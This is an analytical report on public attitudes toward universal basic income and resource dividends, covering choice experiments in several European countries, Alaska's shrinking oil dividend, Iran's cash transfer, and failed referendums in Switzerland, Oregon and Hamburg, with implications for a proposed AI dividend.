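In *What do British people want from a welfare system?*, Nettle, Chrisp and colleagues told respondents what each scheme would achieve, whereas the German, Finnish and Spanish respondents had to guess. The researchers recruited 800 British adults online, matched to the population by age, and asked each to make 15 choices between two schemes. The schemes varied in ten features, including income tax rates, work conditions and means tests. The descriptions also stated each scheme's effects on poverty,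 inequality, life expectancy and mental health.

The effect on poverty influenced people's choices more than anything else. Respondents disliked higher income tax, but would accept a basic rate of 50%, compared with the actual 20%, if poverty fell far enough. Even people who had voted Conservative in 2019 would accept a basic rate of 40% if poverty fell by a large amount. Raising every rate by three percentage points made no significant difference to people's choices, although no major party had recently proposed such an increase.

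Conditions had little effect on support. Respondents had no significant preference between a scheme that required non-disabled people to look for work and one that paid people whether or not they had jobs. They slightly disliked schemes restricted to people with jobs or to people without jobs. No form of means test significantly increased support. Nettle and colleagues found no design that people consistently preferred to a universal, unconditional payment.

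They suspect that people in Britain do care about who deserves help, but pay less attention to it when they can see what a scheme would do to taxes and poverty. Respondents also had ten features to take in, and may have concentrated on the few that seemed most important. Everyone in this experiment saw the outcomes, so testing whether they made people pay less attention to deservingness would require a new experiment that hides them from a random half of respondents.

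Telling people the outcomes also removes one reason for wanting a work condition. Some voters may fear that an unconditional payment would encourage people to stop working and eventually make everyone poorer. Once they are told that poverty will fall by half, this fear no longer applies, and the only remaining reason to demand work is that taking without giving is wrong in itself. The weak effect of conditions suggests that few respondents felt this strongly enough to base their choice on it.

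In a real campaign, nobody can guarantee that poverty would fall. Opponents would deny it, and voters who believed them would again have their old reason to want a work condition. Nettle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that in the few studies comparing conjoint experiments with real votes by the same population, the experiments predicted the votes remarkably well, so people are probably not just saying what sounds generous.

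### Why the results differ

| | Finland | Spain | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 653 | 748 | 4,500 | 800 |
| Features varied | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Schemes each person saw | 8 | 8 | 3 | 30 |
| Effect of having no conditions | Slightly negative | Not significant | Positive | Not significant |
| Effect of paying people who are not in need | Not significant | Negative | Not tested | Not significant |

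Researchers have mostly attributed such differences to national welfare systems. Rincón and colleagues suggest that Finns don't mind paying everyone because they already have many universal benefits. Until June 2020, Spain had regional means-tested schemes but no national minimum income scheme, and Spaniards may have wanted a proper safety net for the poor before considering a payment for everyone. Survey wording can't easily explain the difference, because the two surveys used the same design.

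This difference might be due to chance, though. A significant effect in one country and an insignificant one in another do not by themselves show that the countries differ. If the true effect were small and identical in both, samples of this size could easily produce a significant result in only one. A proper test would compare the two effects directly.

The explanations based on welfare systems also conflict. Familiarity with their own system supposedly leads Finns to accept universality but Germans to reject conditions. Busemeyer and Rinscheid even suggest that Finns' unease about unconditional payments could be a reaction against their universal system. Familiarity may well lead to acceptance in some cases and resentment in others, but a theory that allows both can explain any result after the fact.

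In January 2023 Germany replaced the Hartz system of unemployment assistance with a "citizen's income" that had looser conditions. If the Hartz rules caused Germans' dislike of conditions, that dislike should fade as people forget the rules, and it should be weaker among Germans too young to have lived under them as adults. Repeating the 2022 experiment every few years would show whether this happens.

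Another experiment suggests that results may depend on the questions asked as well as the country. The political scientists Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Clau Dermont compared opinion in Finland and Switzerland, using only different versions of a basic income. According to Nettle and colleagues, people in both countries preferred schemes that excluded recent immigrants and disliked very low payments. Yet the Finns in the 2019 experiment did not care whether recipients had to be citizens. Finland's welfare system cannot explain this difference unless Finnish opinion changed between the surveys.

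The way the researchers grouped the answers could explain it. The 2019 experiment described residents who had held a permit for six months, one year or five years, but the analysis combined all three into one category and compared it with citizens. Germans rated schemes open to long-term residents about as highly as schemes for citizens only, but rated schemes open to people after one year much lower. If Finns felt the same way, their acceptance of five-year residents would have offset some of their objection to newcomers. The researchers could check this by separating the three categories in their existing data.

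Wording may also explain part of the disagreement about work conditions. "Must look for work" adds a duty, whereas "must be unemployed" excludes most of the population. Someone who believes strongly in reciprocity might welcome the first and reject the second. Experiments that use one or the other, or merge them, therefore measure different opinions, although all of them report the result as the effect of conditionality.

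None of these experiments tested its explanation by varying the wording, the range of alternatives or the information about outcomes within one country. Comparing more countries would help test explanations based on national differences, and *Quid pro quo?* (2025) examines opinions across Europe on whether a basic income should be universal and whether it should have conditions. But a difference between two countries could have many causes, from the tax system to a recent scandal, so researchers would also need to follow opinion in one country before and after a reform.

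Neither the unfavourable Finnish result nor the favourable German one settles whether the public would support an unconditional dividend. Where conditions affected support, they usually mattered less than the source of the money. These results are also average ratings of hypothetical schemes. Conditions could matter far more if an opposition party spent a year talking about idle recipients than they did in a survey that listed them as one of several features.

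### Who counts as everyone

A government offering a universal payment must still decide which residents qualify. Diermeier, Niehues and Reinecke (2020) found in *Contradictory welfare conditioning* that, across 20 European countries, two-thirds of the people who supported a basic income also wanted significant conditions on immigrants' access to the welfare state, such as working and paying taxes first or becoming a citizen. These supporters apparently wanted the payment to be unconditional for existing residents but not for new arrivals.

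Diermeier and his co-authors call this combination contradictory, which it is if "everyone" means every person living in the country. But a supporter could hold that members of a community owe each other an unconditional income and that newcomers must first become members. Similarly, parents may feed their son for free but charge a lodger rent. The supporters' answers also concerned the welfare state in general, so some may have been thinking of existing benefits rather than a basic income.

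The harder question is what makes someone a member. If membership depends on past contributions, people face a reciprocity test once, when they join, instead of every month. Most citizens never face this test, so a citizen who has never worked would receive the payment, while an immigrant who has worked for six months might not. This looks less like reciprocity than a preference for one's own group, which research on deservingness treats as a separate criterion, identity.

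The German respondents hardly preferred schemes for citizens only to schemes that included long-term residents, so time spent in the country seems to have mattered more to them than nationality. But someone who has lived in Germany for many years has usually both paid taxes there and become a familiar neighbour, so either reciprocity or identity could explain the result. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to vary years of residence separately from years of work.

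Voters can also object to paying immigrants even if they accept paying people who don't work. Supporters of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, were more favourable to payments without conditions than supporters of the main conservative parties, but their support fell significantly when a scheme had looser residence or citizenship rules. A work requirement would do little to win over AfD supporters and might even put them off, while a longer waiting period for immigrants would probably attract them.

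In Spain, limiting a universal payment to citizens raised support for it, while adding a work condition did not. A government that wanted to protect an unconditional dividend might therefore gain more support by excluding immigrants than by requiring citizens to work. Earlier research cited by Rincón and colleagues also suggests that concern about immigration reduces support for universal cash payments. Political scientists call a broader version of this problem the "New Liberal Dilemma", the prediction that large-scale immigration will erode support for universal welfare states among native-born people.

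Excluding recent immigrants weakens the argument behind the dividend, however. On the common-inheritance argument, it is hard to say why a person who arrived last year should inherit less than a person born in the country last year. If people are owed a share because they paid for it, a recently arrived engineer may have paid more tax than many citizens. Under a five-year residence rule, she would help fund the dividend and receive nothing, so she would have much the same complaint as voters have about free riders.

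## Alaska's oil dividend, compared with Iran's cash transfer

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from public wealth every year since 1982 without requiring them to work. Several proposals for AI wealth funds copy it. It is also the obvious counterexample to Teles's claim that every durable system of social provision needs reciprocity. But the state now pays less than a third of what its formula prescribes, so whether Alaska disproves the claim depends on what "durable" means and why the payment shrank.

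### From oil to cheques

Oil companies pay Alaska royalties, a share of the value of the oil they extract from state land. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of this money into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it in shares, bonds, property and private companies. The constitution forbids spending the money paid in, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the earnings. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Board of Trustees Ethics, Audit & Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026).

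Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can apply for the dividend, and children get as much as adults. The state excludes some people who are in jail or have recent felony convictions, but it does not check anyone's income or work. The Basic Income Earth Network accepts the dividend as a basic income under its own definition, though one too small to live on.

The formula in state law gives each person

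*D* = 0.5 × 0.21 × *Y* / *N*

where *Y* is the fund's total net income over the last five fiscal years and *N* is the number of recipients. As FindLaw (2025) sets out, income here excludes unrealised gains, the paper profits on investments that the fund still holds. A fifth of five years' income would be one average year, so 21% is slightly more than that, and half of it goes to dividends. Using five years means that one bad year in the markets does not wipe out the payment.

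Governor Mike Dunleavy followed the formula in his proposed 2026 budget. The Alaska Legislature's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2026) puts the cost at $2.366 billion, or $3,650 each for roughly 648,000 people. Because the formula pays out half of 21% of five years' income, that cost implies a five-year income of about $22.5 billion.

The governor had to forecast the fund's income for the last of the five years. The legislature assumed in its summary that the fund would realise about $5.6 billion in the year to June 2026, but it realised $8.2 billion. If the governor used a similar forecast, the extra $2.6 billion would have added about $420 to each dividend, for a total of just over $4,000. Alaskans got $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

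### The plan to pay long-time residents more

Before Alaska adopted equal payments, its legislature passed a law in 1980 that gave every adult one share for each year they had lived in the state since statehood in 1959. At $50 a share, someone who had arrived a year earlier would have received $50, and someone who had been there since statehood would have received $1,050.

Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The state argued that the law would encourage people to stay, give them an interest in seeing the fund managed carefully, and recognise their past contributions to Alaska. The last argument appeals to reciprocity, but years of residence are a poor measure of contribution. A man who had lived in Alaska since 1959 without ever working would have received 21 times as much as an oil worker who had arrived the year before.

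In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled for the Zobels by eight votes to one. The majority held that a state may not treat its citizens unequally to reward their past contributions, and worried that the same reasoning would let states ration other public services by length of residence. It also found that a payment for past years could not have encouraged anyone to move to Alaska or stay there in those years. The legislature had a fallback law ready, under which everyone who had lived in Alaska for at least six months received $1,000.

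Alaska's elected politicians preferred a scheme that favoured established residents, but a court blocked it. Thirty-five years later, 84% of voters in the survey BIEN describes agreed that residents, as owners of the fund, were entitled to equal shares of its earnings. Alaskans may have come to see equal shares as fair partly because they had received them for so long. If so, polls taken before an AI dividend exists may underestimate the support it would have after a few decades, provided it survived that long.

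### A reason to guard the fund

Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the fund, expected the dividend to protect it. If politicians raided the savings, every resident would see a smaller cheque, even without following the budget, and know whom to blame. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016), Hammond thought citizens would even stop his successors from changing the dividend formula.

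Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, researchers at the University of Alaska Anchorage, judged in 2016 that the dividend had unequivocally succeeded in its main purpose of building support for cautious management of the fund. State representative Rauscher included their study in *Hearing Request for House Bills 65 and 66* (2017), which sought to restore dividend money that the governor had vetoed. By September 2016 the fund's principal had reached $55 billion, about $75,000 for each resident.

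The growth of the principal is poor evidence for the theory, though, because the constitution would have protected it anyway. The legislature's treatment of the earnings is a better test, since legislators needed only a majority to spend them. They left the earnings alone for decades, but for much of that time oil revenue was so high that they had little need for other money.

Oil prices had collapsed and the state was in deficit when the legislature asked voters in 1999 whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. The ballot question included a promise that dividends and protection of the fund against inflation would come first, but about 83% voted no. Some may have wanted the state to spend less, and others may not have believed the promise. The result was only advisory, but it frightened politicians for years. In 2015, with another large deficit, the Juneau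 Empire's *Most Alaskans to get nearly $2,072 each in oil money* warned that proposing to tap the earnings could be a "political kiss of death".

### The veto and the yearly bargain

In 2016, Alaska's legislature voted to pay the full dividend of $2,052, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, leaving $1,022. He said the state needed the money to deal with its fiscal crisis. Rauscher objected that the vetoed money was still in the fund's earnings account months later and had not helped close the deficit, while households had lost nearly $700 million during a recession.

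Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued to recover the money and lost. Until then, the state had paid the formula amount automatically, without a yearly vote. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the automatic payments broke a constitutional ban on dedicated funds, which reserve a source of revenue for one purpose (McGee, 2020, *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*). The legislature must therefore approve the money each year, and the governor can veto it. McGee doubts the ruling, which depended on what voters in 1976 had understood "provided" to mean. The formula remained law but no longer guaranteed a payment.

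In 2018 the legislature began taking a fixed share of the fund each year for the state's general budget, which now pays for both dividends and public services. The share is currently 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* gives that average as $79.9 billion. The state therefore receives $4.0 billion, nearly two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend as they like. The governor's full dividend would have used 59% of the transfer, while a dividend of $1,000 uses about 17%.

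| Year | Paid to each person | Due under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,052 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | About $2,910 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650 to just over $4,000 |

The 2019 formula figure is an estimate by Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*. The 2025 figure comes from Fortune (2025). The gap has widened because the fund kept growing while the payment didn't. According to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026), the 2025 dividend was also the lowest ever after inflation. It was the same dollar amount as the first cheque in 1982, but US prices have more than tripled since then.

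Alaska's politicians now set the dividend during budget negotiations, often near the end, Newsday reports. In 2023 and 2024 they gave a quarter of the transfer from the fund to dividends and the rest to services. The Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) reports that the quarter came to $1,404 a person in 2024, and that surplus oil revenue added $298. But legislators never made the split binding, and they had dropped it by 2025.

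In 2026, legislators had to weigh the dividend against school funding and the state's savings. The governor proposed $3,650, which by the legislature's January figures would have left a deficit of about $1.5 billion and used nearly half of the state's main reserve. The House of Representatives voted for $1,500, which would have used roughly a quarter of the transfer, and the Senate voted for $1,000. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that their compromise paid $1,000 plus $200 for energy, gave schools another $144 million, and left a surplus of only $40 million. A larger dividend would have put the budget into deficit, and legislators can draw on the reserve only with a three-quarters vote in each chamber.

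Even the $200 relief payment depended on an unexpected rise in oil prices. In January the state expected oil to sell for about $62 a barrel, and legislators talked of a much smaller dividend. The war in Iran then pushed the price to about $116 by May. By Sabbatini's figures, the relief payment cost about $127 million, slightly less than the extra money for schools.

Hammond was therefore only partly right. The fund is larger than ever, and no legislature has abolished the dividend, but residents tried and failed to save the formula. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Dunleavy won after promising full dividends, yet legislators kept paying less. The Juneau Empire notes that since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years, so they evidently still worry about voters. In 2026, another election year, the energy payment supplied the whole increase.

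One reason may be that the dividend's defenders do not all want the same thing. Any parent can be angry about both a smaller cheque and a larger class, and a legislator who cuts the dividend can point to the teachers the cut paid for. Legislators could not justify abolition this way to people who want both a modest cheque and decent schools. Budget rules also matter, because an income tax would need a new law, which the governor could veto, while legislators can shrink the dividend by lowering a number in a bill they must pass anyway.

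Protection of the savings has also weakened. The state is supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to make up for inflation. It moved nothing in seven of the years from 2016 to 2026 and too little in another. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation puts the cumulative shortfall at $4.6 billion, even after an extra $4 billion was moved in 2020. The money that should have been moved is still in the fund, but a majority of legislators can spend it.

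### Dividend, taxes or services

In early 2017, a few months after the first reduced cheque, the market research firm Harstad telephoned 1,004 Alaskan voters for the Economic Security Project, which funds work on basic income. BIEN reports that 72% favoured paying everyone who was basically a full-time resident. Only 50% favoured paying "millionaires and multi-millionaires living in Alaska", although the first group includes the second. Like the Spaniards in the choice experiments, many Alaskans seem to have minded giving money to people who did not need it.

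The survey's draft questionnaire, the Economic Security Project's *Alaska Statewide Voter Telephone Survey* (2017), also asked people to suppose that by about 2020 the state could no longer afford its current services, and to choose between keeping the dividend with an income tax and ending the dividend without one. A majority chose to keep the dividend and pay the tax, apparently a reversal of opinion since a similar survey in 1984. Support for this option was 72% among people with household incomes below $50,000 and 58% among those above $100,000.

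The richer group's answer may reflect self-interest rather than generosity. A family of four that expected $2,000 each would lose $8,000 if the dividend ended, so on an income of $100,000 it would come out ahead by keeping the dividend and paying any income tax below 8%. The question also left out the option Alaska chose, a smaller dividend with no income tax. Someone who would pay tax to prevent the dividend's abolition might not pay it to raise the dividend from $1,000 to $2,000.

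The *Alaska Public Policy Issues Public Opinion Survey* (2019), a telephone poll of 602 registered voters, came closer to the real decision. It found that 54% opposed using part of the dividend to pay for state government and 43% supported it. Voters split 47% to 47% on Dunleavy's plan to protect the dividend by cutting spending heavily, while 52% thought the state needed more taxes and 46% disagreed. No way of balancing the budget had a comfortable majority, and given the four-point margin of error, support for more taxes may have been below half.

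The pollsters then read out arguments from both sides and asked how convincing they were. Four of them are particularly relevant.

| Argument | Use dividend money for government? | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians now set the dividend arbitrarily and spend the rest | No | 68% |
| It is short-sighted to pay dividends while cutting services such as education | Yes | 54% |
| The alternative is an income or sales tax, which would be less fair | Yes | 41% |
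| The dividend has become an entitlement that people depend on, and should end | Yes | 24% |

After hearing the arguments, 44% supported using dividend money and 55% opposed it, almost exactly as before. Some of the poll's other questions were leading, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between 54% and 24% is large. Alaskans who were willing to give up some of their dividend found schools a much better reason to do so than other people's dependence on it.

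That comparison makes the argument about dependence look slightly weaker than it is. Agreeing with the statement meant accepting both that the dividend harmed society and that the state should end it, and someone could believe the first without the second. The statement also did not mention people who refuse to work.

### Resentment or the budget

Alaska's politicians cut the payment by the same amount for everybody, including children and people with two jobs. If resentment of idle people had caused the cuts, the politicians would probably have tried to take the money from those people, for example by requiring adults to work or look for a job. The state does withhold dividends from some people on moral grounds, but it does so for crime rather than idleness.

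The timing of changes to the dividend also fits the state's budget better than it fits changes in public attitudes toward idleness. Governor Walker cut the dividend after oil revenue collapsed, and legislators added energy payments in 2022, 2024 and 2026, when oil had brought in extra money. Nothing suggests that Alaskans became more tolerant of idleness when oil prices rose.

There is also little evidence that the dividend made people stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments began in 1982. Employment in the real Alaska did not fall behind employment in the synthetic one, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

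Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less when they got the money, while others found work because recipients were spending more in local shops and restaurants. The increase in part-time work could include both parents who reduced their hours and people who would otherwise have had no job, and a neighbour might judge the two groups differently. The method also assumes that the other states continued to resemble Alaska, which is a strong assumption because oil dominates Alaska's economy but not theirs.

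In the 2017 survey, 43% of Alaskan respondents agreed that many people had wasted a large part of their dividends on things like alcohol or drugs. But 87% agreed that how people spent their cheques should not determine whether the programme continued. At least 30% must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Competition for the money explains the record much better. A $1,000 dividend already cost more than anything else in the budget except the education and health departments, the Juneau Empire reports. The full dividend Dunleavy proposed for 2026 would have cost nearly as much as the state's own spending on those two departments combined. Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so legislators who want to pay for schools look first to the fund.

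Cutting an equal payment is an unusually regressive way to raise money. Paying $1,200 instead of $3,650 costs a family of four $9,800, which is about a fifth of an income of $50,000 but 4% of an income of $250,000. Keithley compares the dividend to income from a family trust, and calculates that between 2010 and 2024 it raised investment income from 3.2% to 7.1% of the total income of the poorer 90% of households. He leaves out what poorer families gain from the services that the money pays for. Still, the people who lose most from the cuts, relative to their incomes, include those who are resented according to the free-rider argument. A few legislators could favour the cuts because these people lose most, and talk only about schools. Budget debates can't rule this out, but the free-rider argument would then explain very little that the shortage of money doesn't already explain.

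Alaska's dividend offers only some reassurance that an AI dividend would not cause resentment. No one can stop working on four thousand dollars a year, so Alaskans have never had to decide whether they would support neighbours who lived on the dividend alone. Teles could reply that his claim is about systems people can live on, or that Alaskans see themselves as owners collecting a return, with no debt to repay. He would concede a good deal with the second reply, because advocates of an AI dividend want people to see it that way.

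Nearly all the money for Alaska's dividend came from oil companies and financial markets, and hardly any came from residents' wages, but the state still reduced the payment once it had other uses for the same revenue. An AI fund that paid for hospitals as well as dividends would face a similar conflict.

### Iran's cash transfer

In December 2010 Iran began a much larger cash transfer. The government had spent heavily to keep petrol, gas, electricity and bread very cheap, which helped rich households most because they used the most energy. It raised these prices sharply, several times over for some fuels, and paid people cash in compensation. Each person in a registered household was entitled to 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate of the time. More than 70 million people, the great majority of the population, received the payments.

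Like Alaska's dividend, Iran's cash transfer turns natural resources into equal payments without a work test. But Iranians had to accept higher prices in exchange. A family that stopped receiving the cash would still have had to pay those prices, which gave the government a strong reason to introduce the payment for nearly everyone at once.

Iran's transfer was also large enough to seriously test whether such payments make people work less. In *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018), the economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei put it at about 28% of median household income per person. They followed the same households before and after the payments began, and compared those for which the cash was a large share of income with those for which it was a small share. They found no evidence that the transfer reduced working hours or the number of people working. Women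 and self-employed men appear to have worked more, perhaps because some could now afford tools or stock for a small business.

Prices rose when the payments began, which may have pushed people to work more and hidden some of the cash's effect on work. But for poor families that used little energy, the transfer was worth more than the lost subsidy, and they did not stop working either. Critics in Iran still kept complaining that the money encouraged laziness, so evidence that recipients keep working may improve a programme's reputation less than its supporters hope.

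The government did not respond to these complaints with a work requirement. In 2014, to save money, it asked people who did not need the transfer to give it up, but very few did. It then began removing better-off households, which was slow because officials had poor information about incomes. As in Alaska, where only half of voters wanted to pay millionaires, the transfer's universality was easier to attack than its lack of a work requirement.

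Inflation did far more damage than the exclusions. The law did not tie the payment to prices, and the payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. By 2022 prices had risen roughly tenfold, so the cash bought about a tenth of what it had at the start. The government had added to inflation by borrowing from the central bank to fund part of the transfer, because higher energy prices never brought in enough to pay for it. In May 2022, when the government ended a subsidy on imported food, it introduced new payments of 3 to 4 million rials a month, with more for the poorest and nothing for the richest tenth.

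Iran provides little evidence of how voters would treat an unconditional dividend, because its citizens cannot freely replace the people who set the payment. But its transfer lost most of its value to inflation without an open fight like Alaska's. Iranians kept receiving the same number of rials, so no official had to announce a cut, whereas Alaskans knew each autumn how much their politicians had decided to pay.

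## Votes on universal payments in Switzerland, Oregon and Hamburg

Voters turned down the proposals in Switzerland, Oregon and Hamburg, where they had to decide before receiving any money. In Alaska and Iran, politicians created the payments, and most people formed an opinion of them while already receiving the money.

| | Switzerland, June 2016 | Oregon, November 2024 | Hamburg, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
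| Payment | 2,500 francs a month per adult and 625 per child (suggested) | About $1,600 a year per resident | €1,346 a month for 2,000 people, minus their other income |
| Source of the money | Left to parliament | A 3% tax on large companies' sales | The city |
| Yes vote | 23.1% | 22.5% | 37.3% |

### The proposals and their backers

The Swiss initiative had three short clauses, which Social Europe's *The Worldwide March To Basic Income* (2016) gives in English. They required the federal government to introduce an unconditional basic income that would let everyone live with dignity and take part in public life. A later law would set the amount and the funding. At the rates the campaigners suggested, the government expected to spend 208 billion francs a year, or 35% of GDP, and to save 55 billion on existing benefits. The business federation economiesuisse, which opposed the plan, put the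 cost at up to 154 billion in *Nein zum (utopischen Grundeinkommen)* (economiesuisse, 2016), but granted that it would be much lower if the payment counted as part of people's existing wages.

A group of artists, writers, intellectuals and business people ran the Swiss campaign. They tipped eight million five-centime coins onto the square outside parliament and later gave 1,000 ten-franc notes to commuters in Zurich (Gsteiger, 2019, *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens*). The lower house rejected the initiative by 146 votes to 14, and only the Greens and the small Pirate Party recommended a yes vote.

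Oregon's Measure 118 would have taxed companies' sales in the state above $25 million and divided the money among people who spent more than 200 days a year there, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Corporate Tax Revenue Rebate for Residents Initiative (2024)*. Children would have received as much as adults, and recipients would not have had to work. State analysts expected payments to average $1,160 a person in the first year and $1,605 in the second, the League of Women Voters of Portland's *2024 Ballot Measure 118* (2024) reports. Large companies spent more than $15 million to defeat the measure, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2024), and unions, elected officials and some progressive groups also opposed it. Wealthy Californians gave its supporters over $1 million.

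Hamburg voted only on a three-year trial. The city would have paid 2,000 randomly chosen residents €1,346 a month plus health insurance, with any other income deducted, according to Basic Income Today's *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum*. Excluding the insurance, that comes to at most €97 million over the three years. The payment would have been unconditional but, because of the deduction, not universal. A participant who refused to work would have received the full amount while one with a good job received nothing, the contrast most likely to provoke complaints about free riders.

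Hamburg's proposal still did best of the three, perhaps because voters saw a trial as a smaller risk. But the result may have more to do with Hamburg's voters being urban. Basel-Stadt, a city and the Swiss canton most favourable to basic income, gave the full national scheme 36.0%, almost as much as Hamburg gave the trial.

### Polls and results

| Poll | Yes in the poll | Yes in the vote |
|---|---|---|
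| Switzerland, telephone, April 2016 | 24% | 23.1% |
| Switzerland, telephone, May 2016 | 26% | 23.1% |
| Switzerland, Tamedia, April 2016 | 33%, plus 7% "probably" | 23.1% |
| Oregon, before the November 2024 vote | 29% | 22.5% |

Polls differ on whether Swiss support fell before the vote. The research institute gfs.bern ran the two telephone polls, and both came close to the result. The swissinfo.ch article *Poll finds basic income proposal doomed to fail* reports that, after the first, one of the institute's political scientists expected opposition to grow, as it usually does with Swiss initiatives. By the second, she thought people had made up their minds from the start, according to swissinfo.ch's *Basic income initiative set for defeat*. BIEN welcomed the Tamedia poll as a sign of rapidly growing support, but that poll was wrong by at least ten points despite its 20,000 respondents.

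The people who answer such polls probably differ from the people who vote. Bühlmann, Dermont and colleagues (2016), in *Entscheidmotive in den Abstimmungen vom 28. Februar und vom 5. Juni 2016*, ran two online surveys after the vote. These included a choice experiment in which No voters were most receptive to schemes that made foreigners wait ten years to qualify. Both samples favoured basic income more than the electorate had. Several choice experiments in other countries also recruited people online, so they may overstate support in the same way.

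Another Swiss initiative on the same day would have protected basic services at the post office, the railways and the telephone company Swisscom, and limited their managers' pay. In April 58% of respondents supported it, but in June only 32.4% voted yes. Most of those who voted no still agreed that the managers should not earn more than government ministers. They agreed with the complaint about these companies but rejected the remedy, and some people who now tell pollsters that they want to tax AI companies might do the same. Two more proposals lost support before the Swiss vote of June 2026, according to gfs.bern's *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 14 June 2026* (2026).

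In Oregon, a Northwest Progressive Institute poll found 29% in favour of Measure 118, 54% against and 17% undecided, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Measure 118 is Heading for Failure at the November 5 Polls*. The Northwest Progressive Institute (2011) had observed of a ballot in Washington state that undecided voters tend to vote no if they have good reasons to. That tendency cannot explain the whole result in Oregon, because opposition reached 77.5% and would have reached only 71% if every undecided voter had voted no. Some supporters must have changed their minds or stayed at home, unless the poll overstated support.

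### Work and cost in the Swiss vote

The best evidence on voters' reasons comes from Switzerland. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016* (Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues, 2016) draws on telephone interviews with 1,513 eligible voters, held within 13 days of the ballot. Interviewers first asked people to explain their vote in their own words, then read out arguments from the campaign. The figures in the table are for No voters and come from the French edition, *Analyse VOX des votations fédérales du 05.06.2016*.

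| Reason for voting no | Gave it first | Gave it at all | Agreed when an interviewer read it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country could not fund it | 30% | 59% | 88% |
| People would have less incentive to work | 22% | 56% | 86% |
| Switzerland should not go it alone | 1% | 4% | 65% |

Cost was the reason No voters gave most often, but only narrowly when all their reasons are counted. The last column is a poor guide to what decided the vote, because nearly two-thirds of No voters agreed that acting alone would harm the country, but hardly any had raised that reason themselves.

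The answers about work don't quite match the free-rider complaint. A voter can predict that people would have less incentive to work without resenting anybody. Some opponents reasoned that if people worked less, tax revenue would shrink and the state could no longer afford the payments, so their concern about work was a concern about cost. The 56% therefore probably overstates how many people objected to idleness as unfair. But "we can't afford it" is a more polite thing to tell an interviewer than "my neighbour would live off me", so some voters who cited money may have been hiding resentment.

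Votes varied with attitudes to work. Among people who placed strong emphasis on full employment, 19% voted yes, compared with 32% of those who placed little emphasis on it. The initiative would still have lost heavily if only the second group had voted. Household income made no significant difference, although poorer households had more to gain.

The campaigners had presented basic income as an answer to job losses from new technology. Only 22% of Yes voters mentioned such losses unprompted, and 18% of No voters agreed that a basic income would be a sensible response to them. As Colombo and her co-authors point out, the other No voters may have doubted the remedy or that the jobs would disappear. People who have since watched AI take over tasks at work might answer differently.

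### Oregon's tax on companies

Measure 118 is a better test of whether funding a universal payment with company money makes it popular. The choice experiments suggested it would, but Oregon's measure got no more support than the Swiss initiative, which specified no source of funding. Oregon's payment was also only about $130 a month, far too little to live on, so few voters can have expected their neighbours to give up work for it.

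Opponents of Oregon's Measure 118 focused on prices, public services and the wording of the law. None of these arguments required anyone to think badly of the recipients. Advertisements called the measure a "hidden sales tax". Because it taxed sales instead of profits, a company would have owed tax even when it made a loss, and the state could have taxed the same goods several times on their way to the shop. *Vote "No" on Measure 118*, a page of arguments against the measure, warns of five rounds of tax on a single product.

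Higher prices would have reduced what poorer residents gained, but not necessarily eliminated it. Suppose a manufacturer sells an item for $40 to a wholesaler, who sells it for $60 to a shop, which sells it for $100. If all three businesses are large enough to owe the tax, they pay 3% of $200, or $6. If they pass all of it on, the customer pays about 6% more. Someone who received $1,600 would still come out ahead unless they spent more than about $26,700 a year on goods taxed this way, and most people on low incomes spend less than that.

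The argument about higher prices could still reduce support, because it changes who appears to be paying. In public goods game terms, a tax on companies looks like money from outside the group. Once voters believe that companies will pass the tax on, the money seems to come from a common pot that they fill themselves, with a shopper who spends a lot paying for the rebate of a neighbour who spends little. A tax on AI profits would be less exposed to this argument, since a company without profits would owe nothing.

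An AI dividend would be just as open to the objection that it takes money from public services. Analysts told legislators that Oregon's Measure 118 could cost the state more than $1 billion a year, according to Salem Reporter's *'Oregon Rebate' measure 118 could cost state at least $1 billion annually*. Bloomberg Government's *Voters Reject Oregon Corporate Hike, Back Georgia Tax Court* (2024) cited a forecast that the state would pay $17.1 billion in rebates over two years and collect at most $15.6 billion more from companies. Parents could therefore fear for school budgets even if companies paid all of the new tax. Alaska's dividend competed with school funding in the same way.

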